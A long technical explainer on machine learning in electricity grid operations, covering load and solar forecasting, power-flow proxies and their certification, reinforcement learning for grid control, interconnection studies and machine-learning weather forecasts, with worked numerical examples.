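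Operators also have to combine errors from different forecasts. If demand errors have a standard deviation of 200 MW, wind errors have one of 150 MW, and the two are independent, the combined standard deviation is √(200² + 150²) = 250 MW, and operators need 490 MW of reserve. If one bad weather forecast pushes both errors in the harmful direction, the combined standard deviation can reach 350 MW and the reserve needed 686 MW.

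### Gains that operators have measured

In 2021 NESO, Britain's electricity system operator, began a project with Open Climate Fix, a non-profit company, to forecast solar output from satellite images, weather forecasts and live readings from solar panels. NESO's *Solar PV Nowcasting* (2026) reports that the operator's existing model had an average error of 650 MW in 2021 for forecasts up to two hours ahead. Open Climate Fix reduced this to 233 MW and then 190 MW with models trained on data from 2020 and tested on data from 2021.

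A later comparison is less favourable to the new forecast but more useful, because it covers the two forecasts in use at the time. The new forecast's errors were 38% and 39% lower than theirs. It had errors of 1 gigawatt on 5% of days, compared with 23% for one of the older forecasts. Adding the solar forecast to NESO's demand model also cut the error in forecast demand by 8%. NESO and its project partners produced these figures, so an independent check would be worthwhile.

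The evidence for financial savings is weaker. Open Climate Fix's *National Energy System Operator adopts AI solar forecasting to save £30m* gives the annual saving in its title, and pv magazine's *AI powered solar forecasting helps UK grid operator reduce balancing costs* (2025) repeats the company's figure. NESO's report gives "up to" £30 million, based on tests with past data in which better forecasts reduced reserve by up to 96 MW. It adds over £40 million a year, using a rule of thumb that each 10 MW of improvement is worth around £20 million. Both figures are estimates, although the project had listed a measured change in balancing costs among its criteria for success.

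Control-room engineers consulted the forecast daily, and it now informs decisions about how much reserve to buy. The service was available more than 99.5% of the time, but that could still mean up to 44 hours of downtime a year. Parts of the code also failed in a leap year, so the older forecast has to be kept ready as a fallback.

In Texas, ERCOT uses learned models to forecast how much energy its batteries hold and how much power large flexible customers will draw. It retrains them every day on the previous ten days of data and averages the results of seven types of model. In a typical week, the average errors were 6.2% for batteries and 6.6% for flexible customers, but the error for flexible customers was 16%, or about 450 MW, in the early evening, when solar output is fading. ERCOT gave no figures for a simpler method, so it is unclear whether the learned models are more accurate.

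Other utilities are adopting similar tools. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that Santee Cooper, a utility in South Carolina, is working with Google on AI-driven forecasting, though the partnership itself is not evidence that the forecasts are accurate. Hitachi Energy told Utility Dive that its tool had improved market price forecasts by 20% over human forecasters, but that figure does not apply to demand forecasts.

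### The lockdowns of 2020

In spring 2020, governments closed businesses and told people to stay at home. *Improving Load Forecast in Energy Markets During COVID-19* (Wang, 2021) cites falls in electricity demand of 14% in Ontario in April and 13.5% in Spain. The inputs to demand models, such as the day of the week and the weather, looked ordinary, but people were no longer using electricity as they usually did under those conditions.

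In *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020) measured how the lockdown affected an additive model, the type that the French supplier EDF relied on most. They trained it on data from 2012 to August 2019. Its average error was 1.4% before the lockdown and 4.8% in its first month, when the model kept forecasting too much demand. They used observed temperatures instead of forecasts, so weather forecasts could not have caused the error.

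Their remedy was to keep the model's curves but multiply each by a weight that changed as new data arrived. A Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a changing quantity, updated each weight after every forecast:

new weight = old weight + gain × (actual demand − forecast)

The gain controls how strongly the filter responds to the latest forecast error. A high gain lets it adapt quickly to a sudden change, but in normal weeks makes it react mostly to noise. Obst and colleagues knew when the lockdown began, so they could set the filter to react strongly at that point, which reduced the first month's error to 2.7%.

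Combining several models brought the error down to 2.5%. One of them treated every day as a Saturday, because the daily pattern of demand had come to resemble a Saturday's. Its own error was 6.1%, but it forecast too little demand, which offset the other models' errors. Even the best combination's error was about twice what it had been before the lockdown.

The researchers also tried adjusting the French model to changes in Italy, which had locked down a week earlier. This cut the typical error on the first two days from about 3,000 MW to 2,000 MW. But by the second month, Italian demand was recovering faster than French demand, and the adjustment made the forecasts worse overall.

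The disruption led to a public competition, described in *Day-Ahead Electricity Demand Forecasting Competition* (Farrokhabadi, Browell and colleagues, 2022). Teams forecast a city's hourly demand 16 to 40 hours ahead for 30 days in January and February 2021, and received the latest demand data after each forecast. The benchmark repeated the most recent complete day of the same type (weekday, Saturday or Sunday). Of the 20 teams that finished, only nine did significantly better than the benchmark. The benchmark's average error was 15.5 MW, and the winner's was 10.8 MW.

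De Vilmarest and Goude won the competition. Their older linear regression and additive models, trained on data up to January 2020, were each off by about 23 MW when tested on the competition period, far worse than the benchmark. Using a Kalman filter to update the same linear regression reduced its error to 11.2 MW, so updating the model mattered much more than choosing a sophisticated one. They also adjusted their method by hand during the competition and later found that their error would have been lower, at 10.5 MW, without these changes.

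The competition doesn't show how to forecast demand in the first week of a shock, because the teams had months of pandemic data to learn from. *Smoothed Bernstein Online Aggregation for Day-Ahead Electricity Demand Forecasting (2021)*, which describes the third-placed entry, suggests that the period was still difficult because of lasting habits such as remote work and disrupted seasonal patterns in the data. Farrokhabadi and colleagues caution that the winning methods might not work in other places or after other shocks, and that large combinations of models are expensive to maintain.

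### Rooftop solar behind the meter

Rooftop solar causes a slower shift. Households use much of the power from their own panels, so the grid operator sees only the difference between their consumption and their solar output. Suppose a district consumes 1,000 MW at noon and its rooftop panels supply 100 MW in sunshine, so it draws 900 MW from the grid. A few years later the panels supply 400 MW, and the district draws 600 MW. A model trained on the earlier years would forecast 300 MW too much on sunny days but remain nearly right on overcast days, so its average error would grow only gradually.

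The less visible effect is that the demand forecast becomes more uncertain. If the sunshine forecast is wrong by half, the error in the district's demand forecast is now 200 MW, up from 50 MW. An operator who sizes reserve from several years of past errors will hold too little, as in the example of the standard deviation that doubles unnoticed.

Frequent retraining helps, though a model trained only on recent weeks has no examples of rare weather. A better approach is to forecast rooftop solar output separately, using an up-to-date record of installed panels, and subtract it from consumption. Checking that forecast is difficult because few operators meter every roof. Britain has about a million solar installations, and NESO's project used estimates of their output to train and test its models. The national estimate did not equal the sum of the regional ones, so some of the measured error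 may come from the reference data. The same uncertainty affects the alarms that operators need for detecting gradual drift.

### The Texas freeze of February 2021

Most of the power shortfall in the 2021 Texas blackouts was not caused by forecasting errors, although the blackouts are often used as an example of a forecasting failure. *The Timeline and Events of the February 2021 Texas Electric Grid Blackouts* (King, Rhodes and colleagues, 2021) makes it possible to separate the forecasting errors from the other causes.

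| What went wrong | Size | Was it a model's error? |
|---|---|---|
| ERCOT's most extreme winter planning scenario, from November 2020, was too mild | Demand about 9,600 MW higher than assumed | No, planners assumed conditions that were too mild |
| Early weather forecasts missed the severity of the cold | Forecast low for the Dallas region fell from −6.4 °C to −17.5 °C between 8 and 12 February | Yes, the weather models' |
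| The demand forecast of 8 February for 8 a.m. on 15 February was too low | 16,845 MW | Partly; much of it probably came from the temperature forecast |
| The demand forecast of 14 February was too low | 3,540 MW | Yes, though some weather error may remain |
| Gas, coal and nuclear plants broke down or lacked fuel | Over 26,000 MW at the worst hour | No |

The demand errors are relative to ERCOT's estimate of what customers would have used if nobody had lost power. That estimate was 75,573 MW for 8 a.m. on 15 February, above the previous winter record of 65,915 MW. Any model fitted to past demand, whether or not it used machine learning, would have been outside its operating range.

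ERCOT began cutting off customers at 1:20 a.m. on 15 February 2021. Frequency then stayed below 59.4 hertz for 4 minutes and 23 seconds. If it had stayed there for nine minutes, generators could have disconnected automatically, and the whole grid might have collapsed. *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), a staff report from the federal energy regulator (FERC) and the reliability body (NERC), found that an average of 34,000 MW of generation was out of service for more than two days. At the peak, operators disconnected 20,000 MW of demand, according to Coleman's *2021 Cold Weather*.

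A perfect demand forecast could not have replaced the missing plants, but it could have given ERCOT more time to warn customers and to call plants back from maintenance, a step that restored about 1,700 MW before the storm. The error in the 14 February forecast was still serious by itself. ERCOT considers emergency action likely when reserves fall below 2,300 MW, and the error was about one and a half times that amount.

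### Why average error is the wrong acceptance test

Buyers often compare forecasting models by average error, which gives equal weight to a surplus and a shortage of the same size. But a surplus mostly wastes fuel, while a shortage can lead to load shedding.

A forecast with a lower average error can still cause more shortages. In a hypothetical example, a grid holds 392 MW of reserve on each of 100 evenings. Forecast A is always wrong by 150 MW, which the reserve covers. Forecast B is wrong by 100 MW on 98 evenings and 2,000 MW too low on the other two, when it leaves the grid 1,608 MW short. B would still win a comparison based on average error, because its average is 138 MW.

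The costs determine which quantile the operator should cover. An extra megawatt of reserve is worth buying as long as the chance of needing it, multiplied by the cost of a shortage, exceeds the chance of not needing it, multiplied by the cost of a surplus. The best quantile level *τ* is therefore

*τ* = shortage cost ÷ (shortage cost + surplus cost)

If being a megawatt short costs 39 times as much as having one too many, *τ* is 0.975, the level in the reserve example. If the costs are equal, *τ* is 0.5, the level that minimises average absolute error. Training a model only to minimise that error pushes its forecasts towards a value that demand exceeds half the time.

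A better acceptance test uses quantile loss to score the quantile that the operator will use to buy reserve. It also measures how often and by how much demand exceeds that quantile, with separate results for the hours when supply is tightest. The vendor's forecast should have to beat both the forecast already in use and a simple rule such as repeating last week's demand. Thirty ordinary days are too few for this test, because evening peak demand would exceed a correctly calibrated 97.5% quantile on fewer than one of them on average.

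## Calculating and controlling power flows

Once operators have a demand forecast, they must decide which plants will supply the power without overloading the lines. Optimal power flow calculates the cheapest generator settings that meet demand within the grid's physical limits. Exact solvers already do this well. The argument for replacing them with a learned model is speed, so anyone judging such a model needs to know what is lost in exchange.

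### Optimal power flow

Engineers describe a grid as a set of buses, the points where generators, customers and lines connect. The solver chooses each generator's output *p* to minimise the total cost, the sum of *c* × *p* over all generators, where *c* is the cost per megawatt-hour. Its answer must meet four conditions:

- at every bus, generation minus demand equals the power that leaves along the lines
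- every generator stays between its minimum and maximum output
- every voltage stays within its permitted band
- no line carries more than its rating.

For alternating current, the first condition at bus *i* is

generation − demand = Σⱼ *v*ᵢ*v*ⱼ|*Y*ᵢⱼ| cos(*θ*ᵢ − *θ*ⱼ − *δ*ᵢⱼ)

Here *v* is the size of the voltage, *θ* is its angle (how far its cycle runs ahead or behind), and *Y* and *δ* describe the connections between buses. A similar equation with a sine covers reactive power, which supports voltage but delivers no net energy. Because of the products and cosines, a solver can stop at an answer that is better than nearby ones but not the best overall.

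Many applications therefore use a linear version called the DC approximation, which holds voltages constant and makes each flow proportional to a difference in angles. It is quick to solve, but it can't reveal a voltage problem like the one that started the Iberian blackout.

A single linear calculation is fast. Klamkin, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck (2025), in *Self-Certifying Primal-Dual Optimization Proxies for Large-Scale Batch Economic Dispatch*, timed an exact solver on a 9,241-bus model based on the European grid. It solved 240,000 cases in about 12 minutes, enough to simulate one day hour by hour under 10,000 scenarios. They assumed that 24 processors shared the work perfectly, so each case took about 0.07 seconds of processor time. An operator who needs one such answer every five minutes would gain almost nothing from a faster method. Speed matters for large batches, such as risk studies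 with thousands of possible wind patterns, and for the full alternating-current problem, which takes longer to solve.

### How a small average error can overload a line

A proxy is a neural network trained to imitate a slow grid calculation. Developers usually solve tens of thousands of cases exactly, then train the network to predict the generator settings from the demand at each bus.

Identical lines connect each pair of buses. A generator at bus 1 costs $20 per megawatt-hour, a generator at bus 2 costs $50, and all the customers are at bus 3. Power spreads over every available path, so two-thirds of the cheap generator's output takes the direct line from bus 1 to bus 3, and the rest goes through bus 2. One-third of the expensive generator's output also ends up on line 1–3. If demand is *D* and the cheap generator supplies *g*, line 1–3 carries

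(2/3)*g* + (1/3)(*D* − *g*) = (*D* + *g*)/3

The line can carry 100 MW, so *g* can be at most 300 − *D*. Up to a demand of 150 MW, the cheap generator can supply everything. Beyond that point, each extra megawatt of demand requires it to produce one megawatt less. The exact solution is

*g* = *D* − 2 × max(0, *D* − 150)

Suppose the training data contained few hours with demand above 150 MW, and the proxy learned 1.4 where the exact solution has 2. Its developers test it on 1,000 hours. In 950 of them, demand is below 150 MW and the proxy is exactly right. In the other 50, demand is spread evenly between 150 and 170 MW, and the proxy sets the cheap generator 6 MW too high on average. The average error over all 1,000 hours is only 0.3 MW, but the proxy overloads line 1–3 in all 50 of those hours, by up to 4 MW. At a demand of 200 MW, the line would carry 110 MW.

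This proxy would look better than the exact solver if the two were compared on cost. At 200 MW the exact solution costs $7,000 an hour and the proxy's costs $6,100, because the proxy uses cheap power that the line cannot safely carry. Buyers should therefore ask for the size of the largest limit violation before looking at savings.

### Keeping a proxy within limits

Developers have three main ways to deal with such violations. The first is to add a penalty to the training loss:

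loss = prediction error + weight × (amount over the limit)²

This discourages violations on the training examples but does not prevent them elsewhere. *Rethinking Neural Width for Alternating Current Optimal Power Flow Proxies* (Khandelwal, Basistha and colleagues, 2026) compared several neural networks on a standard 118-bus test grid. Its results are in "per unit" values, where 1 usually means 100 MW or, for voltage, the nominal level. In a network trained on squared error, a penalty reduced the largest limit violation from 1.60 to 0.69 per unit but raised the excess cost from 0.5% to 1.9%. In one trained on absolute error, the penalty increased the largest violation from 0.006 to 0.90. Penalties need careful tuning, and their effect has to be measured each time.

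The second way is to repair the output. The simplest repair is clipping, which moves any value outside its range to the nearest permitted value. Khandelwal and colleagues applied clipping to a small neural network with 50 units in each hidden layer. It removed every limit violation they measured and raised the excess cost only from 0.05% to 0.07%. But the average mismatch in the power balance equations fell only from 0.049 to 0.040 per unit, so the settings still did not describe a physically possible state of the grid. Clipping generator outputs would not help in the three-bus example either, because 130 MW may be well within the cheap generator's own range, and detecting the overload requires calculating the flow on the line.

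Other repairs use more of the physics. Klamkin and colleagues restore the balance between total supply and demand by moving all generators the same fraction of the way towards their limits. Suppose two generators are set to 100 and 60 MW, have maximum outputs of 150 and 100 MW, and together fall 18 MW short of demand. The shortfall is a fifth of their combined spare capacity of 90 MW, so each generator uses a fifth of its own spare capacity, which brings them to 110 and 68 MW. This repair ensures that total supply matches demand, but not that the flow on each line stays within its limit.

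*Real-Time Neural Distributed Energy Resources Dispatch with Feasibility Guarantees* (Zhu, Xu and Sun, 2026) presents a repair for local distribution networks that also respects the power flow limits. The method finds a setting that is certain to be safe, then repeatedly halves the interval between that setting and the proxy's answer to find how far it can safely move towards the answer. In the three-bus example at 200 MW, the proxy sets the cheap generator to 130 MW, and the search starts from a safe setting of 90 MW. The midpoint, 110 MW, overloads the line. The next midpoint, 100 MW, is exactly at the limit, so the search finds the best safe setting in two steps. Zhu and colleagues report repair times of around a millisecond.

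The third way, called a warm start, is to use the proxy's answer as the starting point for an exact solver. The solver still checks every limit in its model, so a poor prediction slows it down but does not make the final answer less safe. Klamkin and colleagues cite speedups of 2 to 25 times from earlier work on warm starts, far less than a proxy can achieve on its own. A warm start is usually the easiest option to defend for a calculation that controls real generators, because the safety argument does not depend on the neural network.

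### Worst-case certificates

If the proxy's answer will be used directly, testing on more examples reduces the chance of missing a bad case but can't eliminate it, because demand at hundreds of buses can combine in too many ways to test them all. A worst-case certificate instead comes from treating the trained neural network as a set of equations and searching a whole region of inputs for the largest constraint violation.

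Many networks are built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU outputs its input *x* if *x* is positive, and zero otherwise. To include one in an optimisation problem, engineers add a binary variable *b* that can only be 0 or 1, and require the output *z* to satisfy

*z* ≥ 0, *z* ≥ *x*, *z* ≤ *Ub*, *z* ≤ *x* − *L*(1 − *b*)

where *L* is a negative number below every value *x* can take and *U* is a positive number above every such value. If *b* is 0, the first and third conditions force *z* to be 0. If *b* is 1, the second and fourth force *z* to equal *x*. These conditions reproduce the ReLU exactly, and a standard solver can handle them.

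The example proxy has one ReLU, so the solver has two cases to check. When *b* is 0, demand is at most 150 MW and line 1–3 stays within its limit. When *b* is 1, the line carries 70 + 0.2*D* MW, which is largest at the highest demand in the region. The solver certifies that no demand from 100 to 200 MW can overload the line by more than 10 MW. The overload found in the 1,000-hour test was only 4 MW.

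A network with 300 ReLUs has up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of binary values. Solvers calculate bounds that rule out large groups of combinations at once, but the work can still grow very quickly with the size of the network. Khandelwal and colleagues therefore argue for small networks, although they did not certify theirs.

*Learning Optimal Power Flow* (Venzke, Qu and colleagues, 2020) introduced this approach for proxies of the linear problem, on grids of up to 300 buses. The worst violations it found were at the edges of the input region, as in the three-bus case, and were up to ten times as large as those found by testing on examples. Training on a wider region than the one being certified made these violations smaller. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks for Minimising Worst-Case Violations in DC Optimal Power Flow* (Nellikkath and Chatzivasileiadis, 2021) showed that including the grid's equations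 in training could also reduce the worst violations.

Extending certificates to alternating current took longer because its equations are nonlinear. Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues did this for grids of 57 to 793 buses in *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025). Their method draws straight lines above and below each curved or kinked function, then carries these bounds through the network. This takes much less computation than an exact search, so they could calculate worst-case bounds during training and penalise them. After training, they tightened the bounds with a slower search that divides the problem into smaller pieces.

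One design, the "power" network, predicts generator outputs and voltages, and a conventional program then calculates the rest of the grid's state. This guarantees that power balances, but the bounds cannot be carried through the conventional program, so the certificate covers only the generators' limits. The other design, the "voltage" network, predicts the voltage at every bus, from which simple formulas give all the flows. It can be certified against every limit in the problem, and it ran 6,780 to 60,397 times as fast as an exact solver, compared with 40 to 140 times for the power network.

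"Verified" in this work means that the size of the worst violation has a proven upper bound, but the network may still break a limit. The table gives the largest violations, in per unit, for the voltage network on the 793-bus grid.

| Limit | Largest in test, ordinary training | Proven bound, ordinary training | Largest in test, worst-case training | Proven bound, worst-case training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
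| Generator active power | 0.75 | 3,820 | 0.76 | 4.66 |
| Generator reactive power | 0.39 | 3,559 | 0.54 | 6.72 |
| Bus voltage | 0.01 | 53.0 | 0.05 | 0.35 |

The large improvement in the bounds is partly misleading. The ordinary network's bound of 3,820 per unit corresponds to 382,000 MW, on a grid with a total demand of about 13,000 MW. No real dispatch could come near that, so the figure mostly reflects how loose the bounds were for that network. Worst-case training made the network's behaviour much easier to prove things about, but in the test it did no better than the ordinary network on active power and somewhat worse on the other two limits.

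The remaining bounds are also too large for a control room. Staff can force a generator's setting back into its range, but they can't do the same for voltage, which depends on the whole grid. A bound of 0.35 means the certificate can't rule out a voltage 35% of nominal outside the permitted band. Giraud and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds may need to be smaller before widespread use. The best result was on the 57-bus grid, where they proved that the voltage network never overloads a line within the certified region.

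Certification added moderately to computing time. On the largest grid, worst-case training took 28.3 hours, compared with 19.9 for ordinary training. The researchers limited the search for each bound to 100 seconds on the two smaller grids and 300 on the larger ones, so longer searches might tighten the bounds. Certification also reduced accuracy. The 793-bus network met 98.7% of active demand across the system, down from 99.2% and below the 99% the researchers had set as acceptable. Averaged over individual buses, the figure fell from 89.5% to 84.9%.

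### Proxies that certify their own answers

Klamkin and colleagues consider certificates over a whole region of inputs too pessimistic, because one rare bad input can disqualify a proxy that is nearly always right. They instead check each answer as it arrives. One network proposes a dispatch, and a second predicts a set of prices from which a formula calculates a lower bound on the cost of any dispatch. The difference between the proposed cost and this bound, called the duality gap, is the most by which the proposal's cost can exceed the optimum.

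The three-bus grid shows why this check needs no exact solution. At a demand of 200 MW, supplying everything from the expensive generator would cost $10,000 an hour. Each megawatt from the cheap generator saves $30, but line 1–3 allows at most 100 MW from it, so no permitted dispatch can cost less than $7,000. If a proxy proposes 95 MW of cheap power and 105 MW of expensive power, the cost is $7,150, which is at most 2.1% above the optimum. Less accurate prices would lower the $7,000 bound, perhaps to $6,900. The check would still be valid, but it would reject more good proposals.

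The user chooses the largest acceptable gap, and an exact solver handles every case that exceeds it. With a 1% limit on the 9,241-bus grid, the combined system was 925 times as fast as the exact solver alone. A 0.5% limit reduced this to 64 times, because far more cases needed the exact solver. Training took 70 minutes.

This is a strong result for large studies, but the guarantee covers only cost. Klamkin and colleagues solved a linear problem that permits line overloads but adds a high penalty to the cost. A dispatch with a small overload can therefore pass the check if the penalty fits within the permitted gap. A grid operator would still have to check the lines separately, which is a quick calculation in the linear model. The researchers note that the method extends to other convex problems. The full alternating-current problem is not convex, so a gap may remain even when the answer is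 optimal.

### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate is a proof about a model of the grid, so it may not hold for the real grid if the model is inaccurate. The simplest cause is wrong data. For example, the operator's database might show line 1–2 of the example grid as connected when it is open. At a demand of 150 MW, the exact solution for the recorded grid takes all the power from the cheap generator and loads line 1–3 to 100 MW. On the real grid, line 1–3 is the only route for this power and carries all 150 MW. No certificate based on the database could reveal the error, because the proxy would be correctly reproducing the solution for the recorded grid.

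A certificate's proven bounds hold only within the range of inputs it covers. Giraud and colleagues generated demand between 60% and 100% of each load's nominal value, and a record heatwave could push demand above that range. An operator should therefore check live inputs against the certified range.

The verified limits also describe an intact grid, so meeting them would not be enough to satisfy the N-1 rule. If line 1–3 of the example grid failed, all the power for bus 3 would have to use line 2–3. With a 100 MW limit on that line as well, any dispatch that sent bus 3 more than 100 MW would overload the line without some further remedy. Certifying a proxy for N-1 would mean repeating the proof for every listed failure, often with a different grid layout.

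Optimal power flow describes a steady state. It doesn't show whether the grid can reach that state without generators falling out of step, or how the grid would respond to a sudden fault. Engineers check this with a separate stability analysis, often by simulating the seconds after a disturbance. Learned models can speed up this analysis too, but Han, Xu and Zhang (2025), in *A New Neural Network Paradigm for Scalable and Generalizable Stability Analysis*, warn that such models often fail in unfamiliar conditions, especially when the grid's layout changes. They propose training small networks for each type of component and combining them by fixed rules, so that the same networks can be used for grids with different layouts.

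### Control by reinforcement learning

Optimal power flow usually treats the grid's layout as fixed. Operators can also change the layout by switching lines or rearranging connections inside substations, which can relieve an overload without the expense of changing generators' output. The number of possible combinations is enormous, and a switch that helps now may cause trouble an hour later. The task is therefore a natural candidate for reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent tries actions in a simulator and learns which ones lead to higher rewards over time.

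In 2019, the French transmission operator RTE began a series of public contests called Learning to Run a Power Network. Agents had to keep a simulated grid running while demand and generation changed in five-minute steps. They could switch lines on or off, change the connections within substations and adjust generators. Lines disconnected if they stayed overloaded for too long, and a blackout ended the run. The 2020 contest added an opponent that disconnected lines without warning in one track, and a growing share of renewable energy in the other. A team from the technology company Baidu won both tracks, but even the best agents failed some test scenarios.

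Successful entries usually combined machine learning with engineering rules and physics-based calculations. They did nothing while all lines were comfortably within their limits. Otherwise, they considered a shortened list of actions and tried the most promising ones in the simulator before choosing. Much of their reliability therefore came from the rules and calculations, and they used learning mainly to narrow the search.

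RL2Grid, a benchmark that Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues released in 2025, makes such comparisons more systematic. They built it with grid operators, using RTE's simulation software. It standardises the tasks, the information available to an agent, its possible actions and its rewards, and it includes operators' own rules of thumb and safety constraints. The developers tested widely used learning algorithms and concluded that grid control needs new methods. Buyers therefore have reason to be cautious about algorithms that perform well in games, where they may have been able to fail millions of times without causing harm.

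Real grids also need to be much more reliable than a contest requires. Suppose an agent makes one important decision a day and each has a 99.9% chance of avoiding a blackout. The chance of getting through a year without a blackout is then 0.999³⁶⁵, or about 69%. The simulator adds uncertainty because it calculates a steady flow for each five-minute step and leaves out the rapid swings and voltage changes that matter in a cascade.

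These results support using agents to suggest switching plans when staff have minutes or hours to consider them, but not letting an agent switch lines on its own, even with a separate program to block unsafe actions, until that program has been shown to catch the agent's mistakes. Agents trained alone may also behave differently once neighbouring operators use agents too.

### Studies for new connections

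Before a power plant or data centre can connect, engineers have to study whether the grid can handle it. These studies use many of the same power flow calculations, but mistakes are easier to correct because construction takes years. Delay is the more immediate problem. In Texas, ERCOT has studied large new customers one at a time, and each study could become outdated as others applied. An ERCOT vice president called this a "study doom loop" in KEDT's *ERCOT to update planning process for connecting data centers, other large loads* (2026). ERCOT plans to study applications in batches instead, which does not require machine learning. It is also working with MIT on machine learning for connection planning, as Walton (2026) reports in *Machine Learning Curves*.

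PJM uses an AI tool called HyperQ, from Google's Tapestry project, to help staff review the documents in applications to connect to the grid. PJM expects the tool to shorten studies but has not yet established by how much. An error in reading a document could delay an application, but it would not by itself put an unsafe plant on the grid. PJM Interconnection's *Over 800 New Generation Projects Seek To Connect Under PJM's Reformed Process* (2026) states that the first round drew 811 applications for 220 gigawatts of capacity. T&D World's *PJM Fast-Tracks 700+ Energy Projects into First Reformed Grid Review* reports that 715 projects went forward and that the evaluation would continue throughout the round.

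Other software automates interconnection studies. According to pv magazine USA's *More than 67 GW storage, 14 GW solar seek interconnection* (2026), PJM's process takes one to two years, but the non-profit RMI believes such software could complete the studies in as little as ten days. An automated conventional calculation is easier to assure than a learned model that replaces it, because engineers can compare the automated output with a study done by hand.

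Brookhaven National Laboratory's GridSearch uses a learned model of the grid to screen thousands of possible connection points. It is part of the Genesis Mission, a US government programme that funds AI tools for grid operations and connection studies (Larson, 2026, *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*). In R&D World's *As U.S. power demand surges, Brookhaven taps AWS*, the laboratory's Hendrik Hamann claims speedups of up to 1,000 times and says that months of work now take minutes. He also says the model is accurate, but the article gives no error rates. Screening is a sensible use if engineers then run a full study of each chosen site, which should catch any that the model wrongly marked as suitable. These studies won't find good sites that the model rejected, so engineers should also study a random sample of the rejected sites.

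## Forecasting weather and its extremes

Forecasts of electricity demand, wind and solar output start from a weather forecast, which since 2025 may have come from a machine-learning model. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), whose global forecasts many national services use, runs a machine-learning model, AIFS, alongside its physics-based model, IFS. AIFS is more accurate for most variables. Researchers disagree about how well machine-learning models forecast record-breaking heat and violent storms, and much of the disagreement depends on whether a model gives one forecast or a range.

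### Stepping the atmosphere forward

*An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025) describes a neural network that forecasts the weather in six-hour steps. AIFS represents the atmosphere as values of temperature, wind, humidity and other quantities on a global grid with points about 30 km apart. The network takes the current state of the atmosphere and the state six hours earlier, and predicts the state six hours ahead. A ten-day forecast consists of forty such steps, each starting from the previous step's output, and takes about two and a half minutes on a single graphics processor.

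The developers first train the network on single six-hour steps, using ECMWF's ERA5 reanalysis for 1979 to 2022. In a further phase, called rollout, the network forecasts several steps in a row from its own output, so that it is also trained on the errors it carries from one step to the next. The developers lengthen these forecasts from one step to 12, or three days. This phase uses ECMWF's operational analyses, estimates of the current atmosphere that combine new observations with a short physics-based forecast.

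### One forecast or many

A deterministic model gives a single forecast. AIFS Single, the deterministic version, learns by minimising squared error and so tends towards the average outcome. Suppose there is a 20% chance that hot air reaches a city in three days, bringing 41 °C, and an 80% chance that it passes by, leaving 31 °C. The city's record is 38 °C. The forecast with the smallest expected squared error is the mean:

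0.2 × 41 + 0.8 × 31 = 33 °C

A perfectly trained deterministic model would forecast 33 °C every time this situation arose, so it would never forecast a record, even though the record would be broken one time in five.

Training a model to minimise squared error also smooths the storms it forecasts, because this measure penalises a sharp but misplaced storm twice, once where the model forecast it and once where it occurred.

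A probabilistic model produces an ensemble. AIFS ENS, the probabilistic version, adds random noise inside the network so that each run gives a different forecast. Lang and Magnusson (2025), in *AIFS ENS becomes operational*, explain that its training uses two such forecasts at a time and a loss based on the CRPS. For forecasts *x*₁ and *x*₂ and outcome *y*, the standard form of this loss is

(|*x*₁ − *y*| + |*x*₂ − *y*|)/2 − |*x*₁ − *x*₂|/2

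The first part of the loss is smaller when the forecasts are closer to the outcome, and the second lowers the loss when the forecasts differ from each other. In the example, the expected loss is 3.2 if both forecasts are 33 °C and 2.0 if both are 31 °C. It is lowest, at 1.6, if the two forecasts are drawn at random with the true odds. Training therefore pushes the model to forecast 41 °C about a fifth of the time.

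GenCast, a Google DeepMind model, uses diffusion, which starts from random noise and refines it into a forecast over many passes. Lang and Magnusson prefer training on the CRPS because each forecast then needs only one pass per time step.

### What weather services run

AIFS Single became operational in February 2025 and AIFS ENS in July. ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback* reports that AIFS's errors are 5 to 15% smaller than those of IFS for most variables, up to 15 days ahead. For rain and snow, AIFS gives up to a day of extra warning.

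Wind near the ground is an exception. Kocsis and Baran (2026), in *AI and physics-based weather forecasting*, compared the two ensembles at 9,246 weather stations from July to November 2025. IFS was substantially better at forecasting wind speed ten metres above the ground at every range they tested. Statistically correcting both forecasts removed much of the difference, leaving IFS with a significant lead mainly at short range. The model with the better overall record may therefore not give the better wind forecast, and since turbines stand much higher than ten metres, a grid operator would need its own comparison.

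IFS and AIFS ENS each did better on one of two extreme events in April 2025. Storm Hans dropped up to 446 mm of rain and snow on the southern Alps in 24 hours. Both ensembles showed early signs of an extreme event but underestimated the highest totals, AIFS ENS by more. Lang and Magnusson think a likely reason is that AIFS ENS has a coarser grid than IFS, whose points are about 9 km apart. Two weeks later, in a heatwave in France, AIFS ENS was closer to the observed temperatures from about seven days ahead. ECMWF was still investigating why IFS had underestimated the heat then and in similar weather that spring.

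On 12 May 2026 ECMWF upgraded the IFS and AIFS ENS together. It had to, because in tests the first version of AIFS ENS performed worse when it started from the new IFS version's estimate of the atmosphere. The improvement to the IFS had caused a distribution shift, so ECMWF trained the second version of AIFS ENS partly on experimental data from the new IFS. Anyone who runs their own copy of a learned model on ECMWF's data faces the same problem, and has to find out about each upgrade in advance and repeat their tests.

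NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, has a global machine-learning weather model called AIGFS. According to Intelligibberish's *AI Weather Models Go Operational* (2026), a secondary source, AIGFS forecasts hurricane tracks well, but early versions forecast hurricane strength less accurately than traditional models. NOAA's main aim for version 2.0, expected in late 2026, is to close that gap.

### The dispute over record-breaking weather

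A study by Zhang and colleagues (2026) seemed to confirm the fear that learned models fail outside their training data. They defined local records for heat, cold and wind from ERA5 data for 1979 to 2017, then tested three learned models (GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi) on later weather that broke them. The learned models underestimated how often records were broken and by how much, compared with ECMWF's single high-resolution physics-based forecast. Their errors also grew as the margin widened. Zhang and colleagues concluded that such models are structurally limited in extrapolating to unprecedented conditions.

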